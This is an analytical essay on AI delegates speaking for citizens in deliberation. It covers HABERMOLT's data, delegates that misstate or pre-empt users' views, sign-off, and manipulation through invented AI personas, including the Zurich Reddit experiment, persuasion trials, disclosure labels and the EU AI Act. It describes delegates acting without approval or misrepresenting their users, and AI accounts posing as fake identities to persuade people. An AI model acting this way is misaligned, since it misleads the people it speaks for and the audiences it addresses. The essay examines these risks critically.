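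### The case against delegation

People form their views partly by deliberating, so a delegate that deliberates in its user's place may speak for a view the user has not finished forming. Low and Duys accept much of this objection to their own project. They add that people build civic habits by arguing things through, and that these habits could decay if agents do the arguing.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes that AI should help citizens express their own views and understand each other's instead of speaking for them. Agora is one such tool, unrelated to Cho and Wu's transport simulation of the same name. Its users revise a policy proposal and see how predicted support changes among real people, based on interviews with them (*Agora: Teaching the Skill of Consensus-Finding*, 2026).

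The objection may exaggerate how much people learn from talking to each other. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. If most deliberation happens inside people's heads, Ana could do much of it at home with a good summary. Landemore and Mercier, in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, answer this criticism by arguing that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe.

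The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives some support to Goodin and Niemeyer. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking and 13.9 after sending a delegate, a small but statistically significant difference. But people's answers also drift when nothing happens in between, and the experiment had no comparison group that simply answered twice. And the participants who spoke were talking to AI agents, so the result is weak evidence of what Ana would miss by not hearing her neighbours.

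Delegation also makes a person's silence hard to interpret. Once a delegate has spoken for Ana, other people will take the statement as hers unless she objects. She may be silent because she agrees, or because she missed the message or was too tired to read it.

Silence sometimes means approval. If a lawyer sends a client copies of every letter and the client never objects, the lawyer can reasonably carry on. In a mathematical model by Chen, Huang and Luo, people whose views are close to the AI's default assumption also stay silent, telling their agents nothing because the agents will say roughly the right thing anyway. But people who share an unusual view may also hold back, each relying on the other to disclose it, so their silence doesn't show that they are satisfied. The council should treat Ana's silence as approval only if she saw the statement and had an easy way and enough time to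 object.

### HABERMOLT

HABERMOLT, the platform that Low and colleagues opened to the public, shows how often users do object. By the time of their report in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. When an agent joins deliberations on its user's timer, it chooses only those for which it judges its memory of the user sufficient. If the user sends it to a particular deliberation, it first interviews the user about the topic. Once the agents have written their opinions, the platform looks for a consensus:

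1. After reading the other opinions, any agent may propose a consensus statement for the whole group.
2. Every agent ranks the proposed statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, selects the winner.
3. If an agent adds a statement later, the platform puts it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next update.
4. Whenever a user corrects an agent's contribution, the platform recalculates the result. To prompt corrections, a weekly email shows each user the action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them.

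The third step lets voting continue while people are away, but it records them as lukewarm about a statement that neither they nor their agents have considered.

Low and colleagues compared this procedure with nine other ways of writing a consensus statement. Two language models judged its statements the most representative, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. The judges compared the statements with the agents' profiles and opinions, so the users never said whether they felt represented.

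The researchers tested whether agents expressed distinct views by measuring how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.745 among 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative, and 0.649 among 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on outside systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. Longer memories did not make agents' opinions more distinct either.

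These figures suggest that agents without a topic interview often fall back on a language model's usual opinion. But 33 is a small number, and the users who completed an interview may already have had stronger or more unusual views. Similarity is also an imperfect sign of error, since the agents of two users who agree should write similar opinions. A better test would be to have users write their own opinions first and then compare them with what their agents wrote.

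Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. It's unlikely that the other 83 had all read their agents' opinions and agreed with every word. Many probably didn't look, perhaps because nothing important depended on the result.

The few users who complained give some idea of what the others may have missed. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which a user told an agent what was wrong with its statement. Users often wanted a weaker claim, such as the one who changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a consideration the agent had left out, and one could not understand the agent's expert prose. In three exchanges, the user gave up without saving a new version. In one of these, the user had objected to an argument for world government because Soviet central planning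 failed. The agent conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion.

When a user corrects one of the agent's statements, the platform usually updates the agent's memory, which affects the opinions it gives later. Earlier statements in other deliberations stay as they were unless the user finds and changes each one, and a more useful delegate will have made more of these statements.

### A delegate that predicts a change of mind

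Suppose Ana tells her delegate that she opposes the minibus. At the meeting, the bus company offers to guarantee a pick-up at 4.40. The delegate correctly predicts that Ana would accept the offer after thinking for a day, so it accepts immediately.

The delegate voiced the view Ana would endorse on reflection. Repeating her objection would have committed her to an opinion she was about to give up. The delegate also meets Jarrett and colleagues' definition of a good representative, which depends only on the outcome.

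But Ana has not yet formed the view that the delegate expressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem for theories that base moral obligations on what people would conclude if they reflected. If the theory means the actual person, her conclusion may be unreasonable. If it means an ideally reasonable version of her, the obligation no longer comes from the person herself. Delegates could similarly shift from predicting what Ana would think tomorrow to predicting what she would think if she understood transport economics. An operator could then describe almost any policy it favoured as Ana's considered opinion.

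Even if the delegate only predicts Ana's actual views, it should tell the council that she opposes the minibus but has not heard about the guaranteed pick-up. This is accurate and gives the council a reason to ask her. If the council must decide that night, the delegate could accept on condition that she confirms.

The answer would be different if Ana had told her delegate, "Accept anything that gets me home at 4.40." By accepting, the delegate would then be applying a view she already holds to a new fact. Without an instruction like that, a cautious delegate will sometimes lose an offer she would have wanted. Ana can reasonably decide how much of this risk to take, so the delegate should ask her before the meeting.

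### A delegate that changes its user's mind

Suppose the delegate misstates Ana's view by telling the council that she would welcome the minibus because it would stop closer to her home. Ana reads this the next day and comes to agree with it.

Ana's delegate misrepresented her when it spoke, but if a researcher now asked her whether it had been accurate, she might well say yes. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues generally said their agents had been accurate. Ratings like these don't show whether a delegate matched its user's view when it spoke or the user adopted the delegate's view afterwards.

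People can adopt views they wrongly believe they already held. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, surveyed Swedish voters during the 2010 election campaign. The researchers used sleight of hand to replace some of the voters' answers with opposing ones, then asked the voters to explain them. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted an overall score that put them in the opposite political camp.

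A later experiment, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), found that participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Even so, their attitudes had shifted a week later, and the shift was larger among those who had given arguments for the altered answers. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, and participants were less confident about altered answers even when they did not notice the alteration.

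Ana knows that software wrote her statement, so people who write with AI assistants are a closer comparison than voters who thought they were reading their own answers. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to continue their sentences. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, the writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants were unaware of the shift, and that telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

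For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with a similar assistant. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but they often picked up an idea from the assistant before they had finished forming their own. The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose, so an ordinary delegate might influence its user less, but it also gives its user a finished opinion to react to.

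Whether Ana's new view is autonomous depends on how she came to hold it. If she considers where the minibus would stop and decides that this matters more to her than a fixed timetable, the delegate has persuaded her much as a colleague might. If she agrees only because she assumes she said so in the interview, she has a false belief about her own opinion. She might endorse the view equally firmly in both cases, so endorsement alone is a poor test of autonomy.

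One way to check is to show Ana what she said in the interview and ask whether she still prefers the minibus. This might not always work, because warnings failed in the writing experiments. It would be safer for the delegate to ask for her opinion before it shows her one.

### Who answers for a delegate's statements

Suppose Ana's delegate tells the council that the driver of the 4.40 is often drunk, which Ana never said. Ana could blame the company behind the app, the company could reply that she sent the delegate, and the council could say it only listened. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that delegation can shift accountability and affect how ethically people behave.

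It would be unfair to hold Ana responsible for every sentence her delegate says. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without meaningful control over a system is there mainly to absorb liability. Ana should answer for what she told the delegate and where she chose to send it. She should also correct the false accusation once she learns of it, even though she is not to blame for it.

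The company should answer for errors that its design makes likely. HABERMOLT's prompt, for example, requires agents to state a clear position in the first sentence and forbids hedging. If an instruction like this leads a company's agent to turn Ana's tentative worry into a flat demand, the company is at fault. The council is responsible for how much weight it gives to an unconfirmed accusation.

An employer often has to answer for what an employee says at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Employers train and supervise their staff and profit from their work, and in these respects the company that built Ana's delegate is more like an employer than Ana is. The comparison therefore supports holding the company responsible for what the delegate says more than it supports holding Ana responsible.

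Still, if Ana never had to answer for what the delegate said, the council would have little reason to treat its words as hers. Under a sensible rule, statements she has approved would count as her own and could commit her. The council could treat anything else as her software's report of her views and use it as information, but could not hold her to it.

### Topic interviews and abstention

An interview about the specific decision gives the delegate more information, and answering questions may help Ana form a view. But interviews take up the time that delegates are supposed to save, and the questions can influence the answers. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent is preparing for a debate about banning social media for children under 15. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether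 the state should decide what teenagers do online. Ana's delegate should therefore begin by asking what she thinks of the minibus, and raise considerations on both sides only after she has answered.

The delegate can abstain on decisions that Ana has no time to discuss. HABERMOLT's prompt tells agents to say that they have no clear position if the user's profile gives no clear signal, but this did not prevent the 36 nearly identical openings. Low and colleagues note that almost all the agents in that deliberation had a substantial memory, but they count anything over 200 characters, or two to three sentences, as substantial. An agent could instead be required to cite a passage in its memory that supports its opinion, and to abstain if it can't find one.

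A stricter rule would leave Ana out of more decisions, which weakens the case for having a delegate. But she gains nothing from a generic opinion under her name. As Low and Duys acknowledge, an agent that nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

### Sign-off

Users want to approve important actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that the students objected more to unauthorised actions than to incorrect output. They wanted the agent to ask before it did anything irreversible that other people would see. Making a concession at a public meeting is one such action.

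People readily approve AI drafts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from each writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writers were told to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly very slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

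Readers who did not know AI was involved thought the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs held more extreme views and were more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. When the researchers warned a new group of writers about this effect, the group edited no more often and liked the AI versions just as much. Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is "at best a weak safeguard".

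This may be too pessimistic about sign-off in general. Writers who preferred the AI version often said it expressed their opinion better than they had. Nothing depended on what they approved, and they had to judge the tone and emphasis of a whole paragraph. Ana would find it much easier to notice a mistake in a question such as "Shall I accept a minibus that you have to book a day ahead?"

*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people stop checking requests properly when they have to approve them constantly, so the delegate shouldn't ask Ana about everything. It could describe her shifts without asking, but it should get her approval before it makes an offer, accepts a compromise or votes. If she doesn't reply, it should treat that as a refusal, since so few HABERMOLT users went back to correct anything.

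### Traceable memory

Sign-off will not catch every mistake, so Ana also needs a way to correct statements the delegate has already made. Low and colleagues recommend dividing an agent's memory into separate entries and recording which statements each entry influenced. Suppose one entry is that Ana can easily walk to the main road, which is false because of her knee. When she finds and deletes it, the platform could show her every statement that relied on it and offer to withdraw them all.

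The platform should also ask Ana whether the agent made a mistake or she has changed her mind, which HABERMOLT does not currently do. If the agent was wrong, the correction should apply to everything it said on the subject. If Ana has changed her mind, the agent's earlier statements were accurate when it made them, and she may want to update only those that could still affect a decision.

Tracing a claim to an entry is hard because a model can cite an entry that did not influence what it wrote. The platform could check by removing the entry and generating the opinion again several times. If the delegate still says that Ana would be happy to walk to the main road, the claim probably came from the model's general assumptions, and deleting the entry will not stop the delegate from repeating it.

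## Manipulation through simulated speakers

An agent that misstates Ana's view can also mislead the people who hear it. Suppose a councillor plans to vote against the night bus, then reads a cleaner's account of waiting alone at a stop at one in the morning and votes to keep the bus. He later learns that a language model wrote the account. He may feel manipulated even if he still thinks that was the right vote.

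### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves them to judge, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. They disagree about how to define the kind of influence that falls between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), by Robert Noggle, groups the main accounts by whether they define manipulation as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

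If manipulation must bypass reason altogether, hardly anything counts except hypnosis and an exaggerated idea of subliminal advertising. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more useful version, in which manipulation is *hidden influence* that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On this account, manipulation threatens autonomy because people can't reflect on an influence they don't notice. But the definition excludes a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone, and nagging is commonly counted as manipulation.

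According to the *trickery* account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something minor. Iago does all three to Othello. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because a parent who gives in to a nagging child needn't be mistaken about anything.

The *pressure* account fits nagging well. It defines manipulation as attaching an unwelcome consequence to a choice without going as far as coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation works this way, so several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That definition fits the examples best, although it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

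Lying is narrower than trickery, because a liar has to assert something he believes is false. If the council officer says "a cleaner told me this yesterday" when no cleaner did, he is lying. If he reads out three true stories of assaults at bus stops to make a rare danger seem common, he is manipulating the council without saying anything false. If he shows the council how many people board the 4.40 bus, he is persuading it.

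Philosophers also disagree about whose standards decide whether a reason is bad. In Claudia Mills's version of the trickery account, manipulators know that the reasons they offer are bad, so an officer who sincerely believes that his persona reflects what cleaners think would be careless rather than manipulative. Others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which the officer might manipulate the council without realising it. Mills's version seems better for deciding how much to blame the officer, but the councillor is equally misled in either case.

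### A claimed identity

Councillors have good reason to give a cleaner's opinion of the night bus extra weight, because she has done the job and they haven't. A persona that says "I clean offices at night" claims this authority without having the experience. On the trickery account, it gives the councillor a false belief that someone in a position to know has judged the matter. On the hidden-influence account, the problem is that he can't easily find out that there is no cleaner. An invented speaker can also exert pressure, because it is awkward to question a woman who says a man followed her home, and a councillor who does so may look callous.

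Researchers at the University of Zurich used invented identities in an experiment on people who did not know they were taking part. They ran it on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that AI wrote the replies. According to the moderators' announcement, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

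The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the generic condition, the model saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received another model's guesses, based on the person's posting history, about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the last condition, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

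| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These results are uncertain for several reasons. The researchers excluded posts that later disappeared, which left 478, fewer than half of the original set. If losing an argument makes people more or less likely to delete a post, the percentages are biased. The human figure includes hasty replies, although the draft also ranks the personalised AI above about 98% of the forum's most successful persuaders. A delta publicly acknowledges a good point and may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The experiment also can't show how much the invented identities helped, because the researchers did not compare comments with and without them.

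The researchers defended the deception by saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the posters had asked for opposing arguments. But the posters had asked *people* for arguments, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. Readers can judge an argument about sentencing on its merits whoever makes it, but the credibility of "I am a survivor" depends on who says it. The researchers also said that they had checked every comment for harm, but they still posted comments that used false identities.

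Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that users would no longer trust that they were talking to people, and asked whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that the researchers also wronged the marginalised groups whose members the bots impersonated. A real survivor who disagrees with the invented one must now argue against testimony that supposedly came from someone like her. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a less intrusive method, testing its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

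The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, a spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers decided not to publish after Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Reddit's own detection had earlier removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*.

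Identities can now be faked on video as well as in text. In *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus, 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses Griffin, a video avatar whose maker says it is the first to pass for a real person in live conversation. Seth cannot think of a legitimate situation in which people should be unable to tell an avatar from a person. Councillors who meet Ana by video link can no longer assume that she exists and need another way to check.

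### Many voices from one source

Several people who agree usually provide better evidence than one, but only if they reached their opinions separately. Suppose a councillor has no idea whether the minibus would work for cleaners, and each cleaner has a 70% chance of being right about it. If one cleaner says it won't work, he should be 70% confident that it won't. If six cleaners say so independently, he should be more than 99% confident:

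$$\frac{0.7^6}{0.7^6+0.3^6}\approx 0.994$$

If the officer gets all six objections from one model, and the model would give the same answer however often it was asked, the councillor has at most one speaker's worth of evidence, and only that much if the model is as reliable as a cleaner. By giving the objections six names and life stories, the officer raises the councillor's confidence from 70% to 99% without adding any evidence.

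This counts as trickery even if each objection is sound, because it misleads the council about how many people hold it. It is also hidden influence, since the council can't tell from the six separate statements that they share a source. Fabricated comments in public consultations mislead officials in the same way. A simulated debate that ends in agreement can mislead the council further, because the agents might have reached the same conclusion without hearing each other.

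Simulated speakers can also put pressure on real people by making a view seem widely held. Dev, the cleaner who thinks the night bus is a waste of money, may keep quiet if he believes six colleagues have already defended it. The council would then hear no dissent that might make it suspicious.

The officer could present the same material as a list of six possible objections. The council would get all the arguments without thinking that six people had made them. If he prefers the personas because they are more convincing, he should consider whether that is because they give this false impression.

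### Choosing whom to simulate

An operator can also influence a council by choosing which personas to include. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) shows how this might work with ADEPT, a system in which AI personas debate an ethical problem and then vote. Zohny had two panels of six personas debate how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. The second panel kept four personas from the first and replaced the other two.

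The personas chose among four rules, all of which used patients' chances of survival. *Reassessment* allowed doctors to take a ventilator from a patient whose chances had worsened and give it to someone else. The *lottery* banned such transfers and broke ties with a draw weighted towards people from deprived areas and health workers. *One-shot* allocation also banned them but had no lottery. The fourth rule gave essential workers extra points and got no votes.

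| Persona | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-shot |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | – |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | – |
| Deontologist | – | One-shot |
| Legal adviser | – | Lottery |

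Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but for different reasons. The first panel's majority talked about the sanctity of life, trust between patients and carers, and discrimination. On the second, the legal adviser argued that taking a ventilator from one patient for another risked breaching the right to life. Three of the four continuing personas changed their votes. (The paper's abstract counts four, but the disability-rights advocate voted for the lottery both times.)

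On the first panel, the consequentialist persona, which favours whatever does the most good overall, estimated that reassessment would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. On the second, it estimated that choosing the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by under 2%, and said that public trust, fewer lawsuits and lower staff turnover would more than make up for the loss. A council might mistake figures like these for research. Zohny acknowledges in a summary, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, that personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist or got numbers wrong.

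Zohny concludes that the choice of perspectives can materially change the outcome. His debates support a weaker claim, since the winning rule stayed the same. He also ran each panel only once, so chance may explain some of the changed votes. Repeating each debate many times would show how much of the change in votes was due to the new members.

Even so, an operator could exploit differences like these. One who opposed reassessment could show a hospital only the second panel, where nobody voted for it, and omit that the nurse and the consequentialist had supported it on the first. The system would have produced every vote in the report, but the omission would make opposition look more widespread than it was.

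The officer has to leave some people out of a simulation, and perhaps no choice of panel is neutral, but that doesn't entitle him to leave out everyone he expects to disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", subtle changes in how someone presents a choice, by pointing out that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival off the train on the way to a job interview. The officer could publish the reasons for his choice before he runs the simulation, then report what every panel concluded.

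### Fitting the message to the listener

Good speakers adapt to their audience, and this isn't usually manipulation. If Ana's delegate tells a councillor who cares about the budget that she would pay a higher fare, it gives him a true and relevant reason that he might otherwise have missed. An operator would be using trickery if it presented the same cleaner as a churchgoer to one councillor and a trade unionist to another, because each would trust her partly for a background the operator had invented to suit him.

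A simulated speaker can also be persuasive without knowing anything about the listener. In a trial that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated online with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

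Much larger experiments suggest that personalisation matters less. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the message or using a larger model had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

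Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before national elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that the chatbots in both this research and Hackenburg's persuaded people by overwhelming them with information, some of it fabricated, rather than by tailoring their arguments.

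Two other studies also found little benefit from personalisation. Argyle et al. (2025) found that messages based on people's traits and beliefs, and interactive conversations, did little better than a single generic message. In the Zurich experiment, personalised comments earned deltas only about one percentage point more often than generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Salvi's result is the exception, but it comes from a much smaller trial and so is less certain.

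A large effect does not by itself show manipulation. If a chatbot changes someone's mind with true and relevant facts, it has persuaded them, and the change may be an improvement. It has manipulated them if it invents the facts or selects true ones to give a false picture. People in a short conversation can check very few of the claims they hear, so they may be unable to tell whether they have been persuaded or manipulated. This is also worrying for a council, because a simulated cleaner can supply figures about night buses faster than anyone at the meeting can verify them.

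The trials may also underestimate how persuasive tailored arguments could be. They mostly gave models a few facts about each listener. A bus company could build a twin of a councillor from years of speeches and votes, then test arguments on it. Twins perform poorly on unfamiliar questions, which suggests that this would often fail. But the company would lose little by trying, and the councillor would never hear about the failures.

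### What labels change

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not protect them from being persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same AI-written message supporting it, attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly all the participants told that an AI wrote the message believed the label.

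Earlier studies seem to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several in which people preferred human sources or judged arguments less persuasive when researchers labelled them as AI-written. The disagreement may be partly because people's ratings of an argument don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds. A councillor can sincerely say he thinks little of AI-written testimony and still change his vote after reading it.

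*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 trial that compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In the trial, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group got no notice. Another saw a prominent label before and during the conversation. A third saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

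| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Learning the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect and made participants more critical of the campaign behind it.

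Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the 12.6-point effect is not typical. They also disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to conceal the aim together, so nobody can tell how much each part mattered. A chatbot that was not told to hide its aim might lose less of its effect. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages, whereas people outside an experiment could read the disclosure and leave.

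A stronger warning doesn't always help, either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who were warned that a system tended to flatter its users trusted it slightly less, but the warnings had a limited effect on how far they followed its advice. People may find a warning about a general tendency harder to use than being told that a particular chatbot will argue for a particular policy.

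These trials all tested labels on policy arguments, not on invented testimony. A reader may be right to ignore the label on a policy argument. But if the councillor gave the account of the bus stop extra weight because he believed a cleaner wrote it, learning that no cleaner did should remove that weight. It may not, because people can remember a vivid story and forget where it came from.

A useful label for the council would therefore have to show whether a cleaner expressed the view and who produced it. From a label such as "No cleaner said this; the bus company wrote the profile and chose which answer to publish", the councillor can tell what he needs to discount. "AI-generated" is not enough, because it could also describe views that a cleaner dictated to a chatbot.

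### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates manipulative AI and disclosure separately, in Articles 5 and 50 of its 2024 AI Act. The Act calls those who develop an AI system or put it on the market *providers*, and those who use one in their work *deployers*. These duties apply in December 2026:

| Duty | Who has it | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited manipulation (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | February 2025 |
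| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

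The ban covers techniques that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can't escape it simply by denying intent. But it would rarely help a councillor who has read a simulated cleaner's story. A regulator would have to show that the story changed his decision, even though he had also read a dozen other papers, and that somebody suffered significant harm as a result.

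Article 50 requires less proof but also gives less protection. Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is obvious, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. There is also an exception for text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it or it is under editorial control, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the longer deadline for machine-readable marks did not apply to the chatbot and deepfake duties. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

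If a councillor questions Ana's twin in a chat window, its provider must make sure he knows it is an AI. A realistic video of Ana would have to be disclosed as a deepfake. But suppose the officer reads a persona's paragraph, corrects a comma and publishes it in a council report under the heading "A cleaner's view". The council could argue that Article 50 does not require a label because the officer reviewed the text and the council takes editorial responsibility for it. The review exception makes sense for a journalist who uses AI to tidy up an article and can check the facts, but the officer can't check what a cleaner meant because no cleaner was involved.

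The European Commission's guidelines may settle some of these cases. The Commission approved their text in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (20 July 2026) but postponed their application until it had formally adopted them in all EU languages. The duties in Article 50 have applied since August regardless.

Article 50 requires the kind of notice that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, so that notice may not be enough. They point to the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. A similar rule for simulated speakers could require operators to state whom they work for and what they have told the agent to achieve. Operators could still lie, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

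### Openly framed role-play

Defenders of simulated speakers can reply that none of this counts against role-play that everyone understands. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't deceive the audience. Zohny publishes his personas' profiles and every word of their debates, and he describes ADEPT as a laboratory for moral reasoning rather than an oracle. A council that uses the Empty Chair tool to ask what an absent cleaner might say could be just as open. If councillors know who wrote the profile and why, and that the cleaner isn't a real person, nobody has hidden anything from them or given them a false belief.

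A simulated speaker can be vivid without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Similarly, a persona's account of a dark bus stop can help a councillor feel the importance of a risk he already knew about. The account becomes manipulative if the risk is tiny and the operator wants him to feel that it is large.

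Openness also makes it easier to tell persuasion from manipulation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, people who knew the chatbot's purpose still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Some of them may have been careless or polite, but this shift is more likely to be honest persuasion than the part of the effect that disappeared when people knew the purpose.

But the framing has to be accurate as well as open. If an operator introduces a persona as "based on data from 1,000 night workers", the councillors know it is a simulation but may think it much more reliable than it is. They could also forget the introduction before they vote, or quote the persona to colleagues who never heard the introduction.

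Seth describes a project that shows how a simulation can make it hard to tell what is real, even when its audience knows about the technology. At a conference, a company proposed recording long interviews with Holocaust survivors so that German schoolchildren could ask them questions after the survivors had died. Software would play the clip that best answered each question. If no clip fitted, an AI-generated likeness of the survivor would make up an answer. Even if a notice at the entrance said that the exhibit used AI, the children wouldn't know which sentences the survivor had spoken. The designers would have to label each generated answer, or replace it with a message that the survivor never answered the question.

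Role-play can also put pressure on people who know that the speaker is invented. Suppose the officer has an avatar of a tearful cleaner ask each councillor by name, in front of the press, whether he will take away her bus. A councillor who says yes will still look cruel on the evening news. The officer could avoid this by giving councillors the persona's arguments in writing before the meeting, so that they can answer them without having to refuse a crying woman.

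## Simulated voices in place of real participation

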